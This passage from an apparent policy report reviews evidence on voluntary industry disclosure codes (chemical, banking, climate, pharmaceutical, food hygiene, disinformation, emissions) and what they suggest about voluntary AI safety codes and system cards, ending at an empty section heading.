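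The evidence behind that phrase is thin. King cites a 2005 article, written with Lenox and Terlaak, which found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. The article came out three years after certification began, so it can cover very little of the certified period. King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern, but a code that merely hid the industry's problems would have the same effect. King says that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme improve, and so is not a disinterested judge of whether it did.

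Research on climate reporting offers some indirect support for outside checks. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* examines large American companies in a voluntary disclosure scheme. Emissions rose among firms that had adopted carbon management practices but had not taken further steps such as having a third party audit their disclosures. Companies that pay for an audit may already have been doing better on emissions, so this doesn't show that audits reduce them.

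King and Lenox thought that sanctions mattered as much as inspections, and cited the American nuclear industry as an example. The industry's association inspected members' power stations and had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. This gave members a strong reason to take the inspections seriously, although the information went to the regulator rather than to the public.

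The chemical industry replies to its critics that its record improved enormously. Even in King and Lenox's data, the American industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox accept that members may have done better on parts of the code that their study didn't measure. The industry's strongest evidence comes from Canada, where Responsible Care began. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that members of the Canadian association cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing their output.

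Moffet and colleagues don't credit the code with all of this. In the same years, Canada had compulsory emissions reporting, a separate government-sponsored voluntary programme and legal limits on some chemicals. Members also accounted for more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few non-members to compare them with. Members and outsiders agreed that Responsible Care had got every member to cut emissions, not only a few leaders. That claim is reasonable, but it is based on interviews rather than a measured comparison.

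The Canadian programme was also stricter than the American one of the 1990s. It introduced outside verification in 1994, and the association asked one member to leave for neglecting its duties to consult the public. Some companies had hesitated to sign even the original one-page statement of principles, because their lawyers feared a judge might hold the companies to it after an accident. The association made signing compulsory for members in 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster.

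The Canadian association began collecting and publishing members' emissions and waste data in 1991, and made participation compulsory for members in 1993. Its American counterpart had not done this when Nash surveyed trade association codes. Because the law also required emissions reports in those years, nobody can say how much of this information would have become public anyway. Greenhouse gases are a slightly better test, since members began reporting those voluntarily in 1992. By 1999 the companies responsible for 90% of the sector's carbon dioxide emissions had joined a national climate registry, but the registry was a separate voluntary programme and may have prompted some of the disclosure.

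## Banks and listed companies: counting disclosures before and after a code

The closest precedent for the AI codes is a voluntary code in banking that dealt only with what companies should publish about their risks. In May 2012 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from major economies, set up a private group, the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force (EDTF). Its members worked for banks, investment firms, credit rating agencies and auditors. That October they gave large international banks 32 recommendations on disclosing risk.

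Banks had their own reasons to cooperate. The Enhanced Disclosure Task Force's *Enhancing the Risk Disclosures of Banks* (2012) argues that investors still distrusted banks five years after the financial crisis began, and that clear risk reports could make it cheaper for a well-run bank to raise money. The task force recommended that banks describe some things in words, such as how their culture affected their risk-taking, and give figures for others, such as the assets they had already pledged to lenders, shown in a table. The CFA Institute (2012), an association of investment professionals, reports that task force members debated the recommendations extensively to make sure banks could follow all of them. The task force could not punish banks that didn't follow them.

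### The banks' figures and the analysts' figures

In 2013, 2014 and 2015, the task force asked the world's largest banks which recommendations they had fully carried out in their latest annual reports. Task force members who read bank reports as investors or credit analysts also checked the same reports against the recommendations. The table combines results from the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force (2013), its *Progress Report on Implementation of Disclosure Recommendations* (2014) and the 2015 edition of the *Progress Report*.

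| Annual reports for | Banks' own figure, all recommendations | Recommendations the analysts marked | Banks' figure for those | Analysts' figure for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code | 34% | None | | |
| 2012 | 50% | 8 that investors thought especially important | 33% | 16% |
| 2013 | 73% | 18 | 68% | 50% |
| 2014 | 82% | 5, all on credit risk | 85% | 62% |

The task force later put the 2012 figure at 46%, in a survey that covered ten more banks. It put the 2013 figure at 75% after leaving out a bank that had stopped taking part.

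The average bank said it had carried out 82% of the EDTF recommendations, but only nine of the 40 banks (23%) said they had carried out all of them. The FSB's *2015 progress report on implementation of the EDTF principles and recommendations* (2015) wrongly presents the 82% as the share of firms that had fully implemented the recommendations.

The analysts marked a different set of recommendations each year, so their overall figures can't be compared directly. But for the 25 banks that took part in both of the first two surveys, the analysts marked the same eight recommendations both times. For those eight, the banks' own figure rose from 32% to 67%, and the analysts' figure rose from 18% to 57%. The analysts' figure is the best evidence that banks published more, because it doesn't depend on the banks' word. It may slightly overstate the rise, because in the second survey the analysts showed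 banks their draft marks and let them point out passages the analysts had missed.

The gap between banks and analysts in the first survey was smaller at banks that had helped write the code. The task force attributes this to those banks having more time to prepare. Banks that volunteer to write a disclosure code may also be more open to begin with.

### Where the two sides disagreed

The size of the gap depended heavily on the topic.

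| What the bank should publish | Reports for | Banks claiming full disclosure | Banks given full marks by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from events such as fraud or lawsuits, and the lessons learned | 2013 | 85% | 32% |
| A guide to where the report covers each risk | 2013 | 93% | 46% |
| The bank's main and emerging risks | 2013 | 80% | 41% |
| Minimum capital requirements | 2013 | 76% | 85% |
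| The amount and make-up of its liquidity reserve | 2013 | 66% | 78% |
| Collateral and other protection against bad loans | 2014 | 85% | 35% |
| The risk that partners in derivatives deals fail to pay | 2014 | 80% | 45% |
| Policies for identifying bad loans | 2014 | 95% | 78% |

The gaps were largest where a bank could satisfy the wording of a recommendation without telling readers much. The analysts gave no credit to a bank that listed its outstanding lawsuits but didn't explain what it had changed as a result. Some banks listed dozens of main risks without indicating which ones worried the board. The analysts also wanted enough detail about collateral to judge its quality, which most banks didn't provide. Where the task force asked for a specific figure, such as minimum capital, the analysts sometimes rated banks higher than the banks had rated themselves.

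About twice as many banks claimed full disclosure on the recommendations about main risks and past losses as the analysts thought deserved it. These recommendations are the ones most like the risk section of a system card, so companies that assess their own compliance with AI codes may also overstate it.

The analysts were not neutral either, since they wanted more information and bore none of the cost of producing it. Some recommendations were also unclear, as the task force accepted after its first survey, so a bank could honestly believe it had followed them. When the analysts explained what they were looking for, some banks lowered their own marks. In the third survey, the share of banks claiming full disclosure of their main risks fell by eight percentage points, as did the share claiming full disclosure of past losses. Both shares probably fell because banks were marking themselves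 more strictly, not because they had become more secretive.

### How much of the rise came from the code?

The task force addressed its recommendations to all large international banks, and 29 of the 30 that regulators considered most important to the global system answered the 2014 survey. That left almost no large banks outside the code for comparison. The starting figure of 34% is also weak, because the banks assessed themselves after the code came out, and no analyst scored their earlier reports.

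Disclosure was already rising before the code. *Banks' disclosure and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, Zimmerman and Zer, 2013) scored 50 large banks on 14 kinds of information in every second year from 2000 to 2012. Scores rose for funding risk, for links with other financial institutions and, especially after 2008, for how banks valued their assets. They barely changed for group structure, meaning which parts of a bank hold which risks, and more than half the banks had the same score for it in 2012 as in 2000. The task force's code left that topic out. If disclosure of group structure had stayed flat after 2012 while disclosure on the code's topics improved, the case for the code would be stronger, but the scores stop in 2012 and so can't show whether this happened.

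In June 2013 a committee of the Bank of England recommended that all major British banks comply fully with the code in their reports for that year. Canada's bank regulator required the country's banks to comply and reviewed their disclosures. For the 2013 reports, the analysts gave full marks on 89% of the recommendations they checked at British banks and 82% at Canadian ones. In the other regions, the figure ranged from 21% to 55%.

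The timing of Canadian banks' reports is also suggestive. Their financial year ends in October, so the code came out too late to affect their 2012 reports. A year later their figure had risen 58 points to 92%, but by then they were responding to both the code and the regulator.

The figure for American banks rose by 26 points in the same year, although their regulators had only encouraged, not ordered, them to adopt the recommendations. This is some evidence that the code could increase disclosure without an order. On credit risk in the 2014 reports, the analysts gave American banks full marks on 65% of recommendations, close to the Canadian banks' 75%. But French banks, which also had no order to comply, received full marks on only 25%.

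Changes in banking rules both raised and lowered banks' disclosure scores under the code. Some banks postponed following a recommendation because a compulsory rule on the same subject was coming. In 2014, American banks' score for capital disclosures rose by 27 points, largely because they had finished a trial period for new capital rules.

Even so, the code very likely made a difference. The analysts' marks rose 39 points in one year, which is hard to explain by the gradual trend since 2000. At 14 of the 41 banks in the 2014 survey, at least 20 people were working on the recommended disclosures, which they would hardly have done without the recommendations. Nobody can say how much the code would have achieved without regulators. British and Canadian regulators were demanding compliance with the code's own list, so the two effects may not be separable even in principle.

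The FSB closed the task force in May 2016, explaining in *Enhanced Disclosure Task Force completes its work* (2016) that another survey was unlikely to show significant increases in disclosure. The surveys therefore can't show whether banks kept up their disclosures once they were no longer being assessed. Some of the recommendations became compulsory because the committee that sets international banking rules drew on them when it revised its own disclosure requirements.

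### The climate task force

In December 2015, three days before publishing the last bank survey, the FSB announced a second industry-led group, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, chaired by Michael Bloomberg. Its 2017 recommendations listed 11 items for companies to publish about how climate change might affect them. The items fall under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets (*Paradigm Shift in Sustainability Disclosure Analysis*, 2023). Companies could publicly declare their support for the recommendations, much as AI developers sign a code.

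The task force's final status report, from October 2023, found that 58% of the large companies it reviewed had published at least five of the 11 items for 2022, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had published all 11. Companies were least likely to disclose how well their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, which is arguably what an investor would most want to know.

These figures are hard to use as evidence for the code. The review covered large companies whether or not they had declared support, so it can't show the effect of declaring support. Several governments were also making climate reporting compulsory in the same years. The task force used software to look for each item in companies' reports. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021) points out that the task force's 2019 review checked whether companies had complied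 but not the quality of the information.

### Sorting sentences by machine

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2021), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, used similar software to test whether supporters of the climate recommendations disclosed more or only chose the easy items. They built their model, ClimateBERT, from a general language model that had already learned the patterns of ordinary English from large amounts of text. They trained it further on thousands of sentences labelled with the task force's four headings, until it could estimate which heading, if any, a new sentence belonged under.

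A sentence such as "The board reviews climate risks twice a year" would count as governance, and "We will halve our factories' emissions by 2030" would count as metrics and targets. The model sorts every sentence in more reports than a team of people could read, so researchers can see how much each company wrote under each heading and whether that changed after it declared support.

According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of such research, Bingler and colleagues found that announcing support did not lead to more disclosure, and that companies published little on strategy or on metrics and targets. In a summary for investors, they write that supporters often rearranged information they already had to fit the new headings, and favoured the categories that required the least material disclosures.

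PIRG's callers had found the same tendency at chemical plants, which were more willing to discuss their procedures than their hazards. A total count of disclosed items would hide this difference, so anyone measuring the effect of an AI code should count disclosures of safety procedures and test results separately.

The study's model sorts sentences by subject, so it can put a precise target and an empty aspiration in the same category. The study also appeared less than four years after the recommendations, before the biggest increase in the task force's own figures. The study's findings and the task force's could both be right if early supporters did little and companies did much more once they expected compulsory reporting.

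A follow-up study, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), addressed the problem of empty statements. It used versions of the model to find passages in which a company commits to act on climate change and to classify each as specific or vague. The study measures "cheap talk" as the vague share of these commitments, so a company that makes 40 commitments, 26 of them vague, scores 65%. The researchers applied this measure to 14,584 annual reports that large listed companies published between 2010 and 2020.

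According to the summary in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), companies that took part in voluntary disclosure tended to have more cheap talk. Companies with more cheap talk also had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Targeted engagement, in which investors press a particular company to change, was the only kind of initiative associated with less cheap talk.

This evidence does not prove that voluntary disclosure makes companies vaguer. There could be a selection effect, since a company with a poor reputation may have more reason both to declare support and to write reassuring prose. *Detecting Greenwashing* describes other research in which bigger emitters published more about climate change, perhaps to improve their image. The measure also covers only annual reports, and a company may put the details in a separate sustainability report.

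The researchers seem to have become more careful about cause and effect. The working paper by Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022), *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, stated that engagement initiatives "effectively reduce cheap talk". In the later version, Bingler and colleagues say only that engagement "is associated with" less of it.

### Comply or explain

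A company that skips one of the climate recommendations doesn't have to mention it, so the analysts in the bank survey asked banks to say which recommendations they had not followed and why. British listed companies have had a similar rule, known as "comply or explain", since the 1990s.

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out good practice for boards. For example, a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. A company may ignore this, but the stock market's listing rules require it to say so and give its reasons. The code therefore combines voluntary standards with a legal duty to report departures.

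Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, was still publishing advice on how to write better explanations in 2021.

One reason may be that shareholders rarely cared. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li (2006) studied large companies that repeatedly departed from the code, and suggested that investors judged the departures by financial performance. Investors would accept a weak explanation from a company whose shares were doing well. If AI investors behave in the same way, they are unlikely to penalise a fast-growing developer for a missing safety test.

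A comply-or-explain rule would still improve on most AI codes, because readers would at least know what was missing. However, every developer would probably soon use the same stock sentence about security to explain its gaps. The rule would work better if the code required each explanation to include a few specific facts, such as whether the company had run the test and who outside the company had seen the results.

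### A code with a body that names companies

When a private equity fund buys the whole of a listed company, that company no longer has to publish everything a listed company must. In 2007, after several large takeovers, British unions and members of Parliament criticised the funds for secrecy. The private equity industry's association asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to write disclosure guidelines. Under the guidelines, large British companies owned by private equity should publish an annual report with much of the information that a listed company would give, including their main risks and who owns them.

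Companies follow the guidelines on a comply-or-explain basis. A monitoring body, now called the Private Equity Reporting Group, reviews a sample of their reports each year and publishes its findings. It can name companies that fall short but can't fine them. Companies therefore know that the group may check their reports against a fixed list. Most AI developers can't expect a similar check under their codes.

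The arrangement probably does encourage companies to fill gaps, since doing so harms them much less than appearing on a public list of offenders. But good compliance figures would not show how much the guidelines had added, because nobody knows what the same companies would have disclosed without them, and the industry adopted them while politicians were considering tougher measures. The industry's association also supports the monitoring body, which might make that body reluctant to embarrass members. Naming is probably a weaker threat in private equity than it would be in AI, because few people have heard of the companies on the list, whereas a finding against OpenAI or Google would make the news.

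### What investors can achieve by asking

Shareholders can press a company to disclose even without a code. In the United States, a shareholder with a modest stake can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory, but managers dislike losing them, and shareholders often withdraw a proposal in return for a promise.

Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, tested whether shareholder pressure increases disclosure. They compared large American companies that had received environmental shareholder proposals with others that had not, and measured disclosure using companies' answers to a yearly climate questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit organisation. Companies disclosed more about their climate risks after a proposal. The effect was larger when the proposal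 came from an institutional investor, such as a pension fund, and larger still when that investor tended to hold shares for the long term.

Companies that disclosed after such pressure were also worth more on the stock market afterwards. That supports the unravelling argument, because it suggests investors had been assuming something worse than the truth. The companies may have waited to be asked because they underestimated the reward, or because their managers worried more about lawsuits and extra work than about the share price.

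Activists choose their targets, so some of these companies may have been about to disclose anyway. *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors* (Emirhan Ilhan and colleagues, 2023) partly avoids this problem by studying a French law that required institutional investors to report on the climate risks in their own portfolios. The law gave these investors a new reason to demand information from companies they already owned, and disclosure then improved at companies with more French institutional shareholders. Because the law applied to the investors, the companies' own plans are unlikely to explain the improvement.

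Pressure on one company can also affect others. Erin Reid and Michael Toffel (2009) found that large American companies were more likely to answer CDP's questionnaire if shareholders had targeted another company in the same industry. Spillovers like this make comparisons between signatories and non-signatories misleading.

These studies fit the finding that investor engagement was associated with less empty talk. A specific request from a shareholder seems to be more effective than a general declaration of support. This is hard to apply to AI, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat any proposal they dislike, and privately held developers have no such annual vote. Large business customers may have more influence, because they can refuse to sign a contract until they have seen the safety tests.

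### What finance has that AI may lack

Disclosing risks can benefit a bank because lenders charge riskier banks more. Sowerbutts and colleagues write that, to restrain a bank, investors need information, the ability to understand it, power over the bank and a reason to use that power. Even lenders often lacked a reason, because they expected governments to rescue any large bank in trouble. In 2012, the prospect of outside support raised the credit ratings of the banks in the study by nearly three notches on average.

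Investors in AI developers have an even weaker reason to study the risks, since much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Shareholders lose money only if the harm leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, and they can't lose more than they invested. An investor could therefore read a system card carefully and still rationally ignore most of it.

Banks also have supervisors who see their confidential figures and can tell when a public report leaves something out. Among the AI codes, only the EU's gives a regulator a comparable role. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures* (2019) notes that large banks may avoid voluntary disclosures that could invite more oversight. An AI company might likewise write a more cautious system card if it expected a regulator to ask questions about the card.

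The third advantage is that international rules define terms such as "capital", so readers can compare two banks. Even so, before the crisis banks had so much freedom over presentation that readers found comparison difficult. Calver and Owladi (2017), in *Pillar 3 disclosures*, describe how the international rules on credit risk went from five flexible tables to five flexible tables and ten fixed templates. AI developers have no such templates. Two system cards may both report a biology test, but the tests may differ in their questions, the tools given to the model and the thresholds for concern.

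A fixed reporting format makes a missing item easier to spot. Sowerbutts and colleagues suggest that once a bank has started to publish a figure, investors expect to see it every year, and dropping it can make them suspicious. An AI developer that reports a different set of tests with each new model can drop an awkward one without attracting the same attention. A standard format doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the disclosures, however. By 2013 the annual reports of major British banks averaged more than 300 pages, and the useful items were usually scattered through them.

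## Voluntary codes compared with legal duties and threatened laws

Drug companies in Britain publish their payments to doctors under an industry code, while in the United States a federal law requires it. Comparing the two registers gives some idea of how much disclosure a government loses by accepting a code instead of passing a law. Food hygiene ratings, online disinformation and carbon emissions allow similar comparisons.

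### Payments to doctors

Drug companies pay doctors to speak at conferences, advise on products and help run trials. These payments can bias treatment, so patients have reason to want to know about them. In 2016, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) opened a public register, Disclosure UK, starting with payments made in 2015. ABPI members have to report their payments, and other companies can choose to follow the same code. According to *Analysis of Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to UK Health Care Organizations in 2015*, 52 of the 53 members reported payments to healthcare organisations in the first year, as did 49 non-members.

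Companies must report to the American register, Open Payments, or face penalties. For 2026, they must report payments of $13.82 or more, and smaller ones if a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13, according to *Data Collection* by CMS, the federal agency that runs the register.

At first, British companies generally named a doctor only if the doctor agreed, and added the other payments to an anonymous total. ABPI's *Disclosure UK 2025* estimates that companies named 93.6% of the health professionals they paid in 2025, compared with an ABPI estimate of 55% for 2015. ABPI had campaigned for naming, but companies had also changed their legal argument. More than 60 of the 150 that reported for 2025 relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that doesn't require the doctor's consent.

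These percentages leave out payments for research, which make up 70% of the money. Each company publishes its research payments only as a total, without naming the recipients. The last row of the table, calculated from the association's figures, includes research payments.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals named, research excluded (estimate) | 80.8% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
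| Value of non-research payments with a named recipient | 95.8% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Value of all payments with a named recipient | 31% | 31% | 30% |

The industry's usual benchmark, in the first row, rose by almost 13 points in two years. The share of money that readers could trace to a recipient fell slightly over the same period, because companies increased research spending faster than other payments.

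Research takes up a similar share of the American register. PALTmed's *CMS publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments data* (2026) reports that research accounted for $9.50 billion of the 2025 payments, and CMS puts the total at $14.67 billion. American companies must name the recipients of research money too, although they can delay publishing some payments for work on new products by up to four years. ABPI defends its totals by citing confidentiality agreements, differences between countries and the burden of extra paperwork on clinical trials. The American register suggests that companies can overcome at least some of these obstacles when they have to.

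Piotr Ozieranski, Shai Mulinari and other researchers have spent years looking for gaps in Disclosure UK. The University of Bath's *Researchers call for legislative reform to improve transparency in drug company payments* describes an analysis of 2015 to 2022, when companies reported £3.3 billion of research payments without naming recipients. AstraZeneca, Allergan and Bristol Myers Squibb classified more than 90% of their payments as research, which raises the suspicion that some companies apply the term too broadly. Even for other payments, Allergan named as few as 15% of its recipients. Novo Nordisk failed to report about £7.8 million in payments to more than 150 professionals and organisations. Vertex didn't have to report anything because it had never joined the code.

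A law could close the research exemption and cover Vertex, but it wouldn't necessarily have caught Novo Nordisk, since companies can also leave payments out of a compulsory register. The British code was broader than the American law in that it covered nurses and pharmacists from the start, whereas the American register began with doctors and teaching hospitals and added some nurses later.

*Accessibility and quality of drug company disclosures of payments to healthcare professionals* (Ozierański, Martinon and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 European countries. Industry codes operated in 30 of them, but the industry had set up a central database in only five. In 23 others, each company posted its payments on its own website, usually as a PDF. Some companies posted unsearchable, low-resolution images of the text. Of the 15 countries where the state was wholly or partly in charge, 13 had central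 databases.

The registers required by law also had faults. Turkey's was closed to the public, and part of Greece's consisted of images. Users could search Disclosure UK and download all of it, which they couldn't do with the registers that Portuguese and Romanian law required. France's legally required register was the best in Europe, but Disclosure UK was better than many that governments had created.

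Spain and the Netherlands used an option between a voluntary code and a new disclosure law. Their data protection authorities confirmed that companies could name recipients without asking for consent, which removed the industry's main reason for anonymity. A regulator might likewise reduce the legal risk of publishing AI test results by clarifying existing law.

### Hygiene ratings on restaurant doors

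Britain and America differ in too many ways for a comparison of their drug registers to isolate the effect of a law. England and Wales are a closer match because they share a food hygiene rating scheme. Council inspectors score restaurants, takeaways and food shops from 0 to 5, and the Food Standards Agency publishes the scores online for both countries. Since November 2013, Welsh businesses have also had to display their score at the entrance or risk a £200 penalty. In England, displaying the score is voluntary.

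In the agency's audits in the early 2020s, about nine in ten Welsh businesses displayed their ratings, compared with about two-thirds of English ones. English businesses rated 5 were much more likely to display their rating than those rated 3 or lower. Similarly, senders with low numbers in the laboratory games mostly stayed silent.

Many English businesses with top scores also left the sticker off, which is harder to explain with economic theory, because the sticker is free and shows a good score that an inspector has already verified. Perhaps the owner lost it or doubted that customers would care. These businesses make it easier for those with poor hygiene to go unnoticed, since a customer who sees no sticker can't safely assume the worst. A legal duty to disclose removes the harmless reasons for silence, which makes silence more informative.

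The comparison isn't perfect, because display in England rose during the 2010s without a law. Display is also about the easiest kind of disclosure to compel, because an official has already produced a single number and anyone walking past can see whether it is on the door. Before a government could require AI developers to display a safety score, someone would have to decide what it should measure and who should award it.

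### The disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a closer parallel to the AI codes and involves some of the same companies. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised, among other things, to label political advertising, act against fake accounts and report on their progress.

The companies assessed themselves. In 2020 the European Commission and a group of national broadcasting regulators reviewed the results. Both found that the companies had interpreted the commitments differently and provided too little data, especially about individual countries, for outsiders to check what they had done. For example, a company could report how many accounts it had removed worldwide without giving figures for Ireland or Poland.

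The signatories agreed to a more detailed code in 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 measures and a common reporting template. When the first reports came out in February 2023, the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's report for lacking data. Twitter left the code that May. Public criticism was a kind of sanction, but a company that no longer minded it could leave the code.

After leaving the code, Twitter, by then called X, was still subject to the Digital Services Act, an EU law whose duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. Two concerned disclosure, because X had not kept a proper public archive of its advertisements or given researchers adequate access to data. The third was its misleading use of blue check marks. A voluntary code could not have imposed this fine, though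 the fine came more than two years after the duties began to apply.

The platforms' longer reports were still hard to check. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined their reports for the first half of 2024 and found that companies often described a policy or a tool without providing the data needed to judge whether it worked.

In July 2025 the code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework. The independent auditors that the Act requires for large platforms must now also check whether the companies have kept the commitments they signed. But each company could still choose which commitments to sign, and several signed fewer than before. According to the campaign group Democracy Reporting International, the large platforms dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022, and support for fact-checking was among the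 main areas cut.

The approaching audits may have made companies more careful about what they promised. The law was probably not the only cause, because American politics had also changed by early 2025, when Meta was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. Still, attaching legal consequences to a voluntary AI code will probably lead some signatories to cut down their promises first. xAI may have done this when it accepted only the safety chapter of the EU's AI code.

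### What a law adds when companies already disclose

Carbon emissions reporting provides a way to test whether a law adds much when companies already disclose voluntarily, as the leading AI developers do by publishing system cards. Many companies reported their emissions, often through CDP's climate questionnaire, before governments required them to.

Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* compared 150 British companies that had published their emissions before the law with 281 foreign companies that also reported voluntarily but faced no new law. The two groups' emissions had followed similar paths up to 2012. Afterwards, the British companies' emissions fell by 11.8% relative to the foreign companies', and their emissions per dollar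 of revenue fell by 11.7%.

These companies had no new information to disclose about themselves. Grewal's explanation for the law's effect on them is that they learned about their rivals. If four of the ten companies in an industry publish their emissions, the one with the lowest emissions may turn out to be only fifth once the other six have to publish. The companies whose ranking worsened in this way made the largest cuts, especially if they saw their emissions as a risk to their reputation. Companies in high-emission industries also cut more, perhaps because they expected a carbon tax to follow.

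A disclosure law for AI could have a similar effect on developers that consider themselves more careful than their competitors, but only if their test results were as easy to compare as tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The study measures conduct, and its design cannot show whether the law improved the reports of companies that already published them. Grewal removed 46 British and 94 foreign companies that had changed how they reported, because such a change could have looked like a cut in emissions. Those companies would have been among the most interesting for a study of disclosure. *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on this question by Comyns, which finds that both the quantity and the quality of climate reporting rise under compulsory schemes.

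Grewal's sample also gives a rough idea of how many companies voluntary reporting had missed. The law covered 565 companies of the kind Grewal wanted to study. Grewal dropped 332 of them, or 59%, because they had no emissions figures from before the law or too few to show a trend. Some of the 332 had published figures for a year or two, so the share that had disclosed nothing was lower. Still, most of the 565 companies lacked a usable public record after years of requests from investors.

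American power stations allow a different test, because their emissions were already public when Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created a national reporting programme in 2010. The programme put the data, which had been scattered and hard to use, on an interactive map. It applied only to sites that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power stations in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to those outside it. The cut was 10% at stations owned by publicly listed companies, which suggests that shareholders were paying attention.

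Some companies owned stations on both sides of the threshold. Their emission rates fell at the stations in the programme and rose by between 25% and 56% at those too small to be included. The owners evidently cared more about appearing clean than about reducing pollution, although these percentages overstate the damage because the smaller stations produced less pollution to begin with.

AI disclosure rules have thresholds too, so a developer could shift its riskiest work to a model that falls outside them. A different warning comes from Bauckloh and colleagues, who found that companies in the American programme cut their emissions relative to revenue by more than other companies did, but cut their total emissions by less.

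One comparison favours the voluntary scheme. In *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, Matisoff (2011) compared power stations whose owners answered the CDP questionnaire with stations that had to report under state laws, using a separate matched control group for each set. CDP participation was associated with lower emissions per unit of electricity, while the state laws made no measurable difference. Neither reduced total emissions. Although Matisoff matched the stations as well as the data allowed, managers who volunteer may already be planning improvements. Matisoff concluded that taking part in CDP reflected changes the managers were making.

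The quality of the two schemes may also have mattered. CDP kept companies' answers in a searchable database and revised its questions every year. State figures were sometimes incomplete or out of date, and anyone who wanted them had to go to the state's energy office. A legal duty to report is unlikely to put much pressure on a company if nobody looks at the reports.

### When the law is only a threat

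Economists such as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett predict that companies will do more under a code if they think a law is likely. The evidence so far mostly supports this prediction, with one important exception.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's 2008 article, *Coerced Confessions*, examines why companies report themselves under an American programme in which the EPA reduces penalties for those that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. Factories were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Much of this apparently voluntary disclosure therefore depended on inspections and enforcement. However, the companies were reporting to the regulator, and a lower penalty is a more direct reward than an AI developer gets for publishing a bad test result.

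*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studies which companies keep their promises to police themselves. It follows American factories covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made that promise. Regulators tended to keep heavy surveillance on the factories that followed through, and on their competitors. Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

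Explicit threats are the exception. Factories that made their promise while a regulator was threatening them with sanctions were less likely to keep it than those that made it without such a threat. A plausible reason is that a company under threat wants the regulator to leave it alone, and the promise itself may be enough to achieve that. But regulators choose whom to inspect and threaten, so the threatened factories may have been worse in ways the data don't capture.

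These findings suggest that regular inspection would make an AI code more effective than a strong threat of legislation before companies sign it. Most AI codes were adopted under at least a vague threat of legislation and have no inspectors. The findings are also discouraging because the developers whose compliance matters most, those with a history of breaking their promises, are probably the least likely to keep new ones.

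Studies of the CDP questionnaire are more directly relevant to AI because they deal with public disclosure. Reid and Toffel's 2009 study of shareholder pressure also found that large American companies were more likely to answer the questionnaire if they faced a threat of state climate regulation. Hsueh's *Voluntary climate action and credible regulatory threat* (2019) examines a national threat, the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which was meant to limit carbon emissions from power stations.

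Hsueh studied the Global 500, a group of the world's largest companies, from 2011 to 2015. The plan threatened companies in the United States much more than those elsewhere, so Hsueh could compare how the two groups' answers changed as it approached. The method also accounts for the possibility that companies that chose to answer had more to say than those that didn't. American companies acted ahead of the stricter rules. Among companies that disclosed, in any country, the plan was associated with fuller disclosure at those whose management was set up to deal with climate issues.

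The plan covered emissions and would not have required most of these companies to publish anything. If the result holds more widely, the threat of a law on conduct, such as a licensing requirement for training large models, could lead AI developers to disclose more even if the law had no disclosure clause. Companies may disclose to show the government that they are already responsible, or to influence the rules.

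The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and it never took effect. The suspension would have been a good test of whether disclosure declines when the threat of regulation weakens, but Hsueh's data end just before it.

*Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?*, which covers American companies in the S&P 500 over much the same period, finds that the threat led to different kinds of disclosure in different industries. In high-emission industries, companies that were already efficient used their answers to present themselves to regulators as leaders. In consumer industries, companies disclosed a great deal regardless of their emissions, which the study calls "cheap talk". AI developers resemble both groups because they are the obvious target of any AI law and many also sell to the public. A threatened law could therefore produce careful reports from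 some and advertising from others.

### Do codes come sooner, and do they get in the way?

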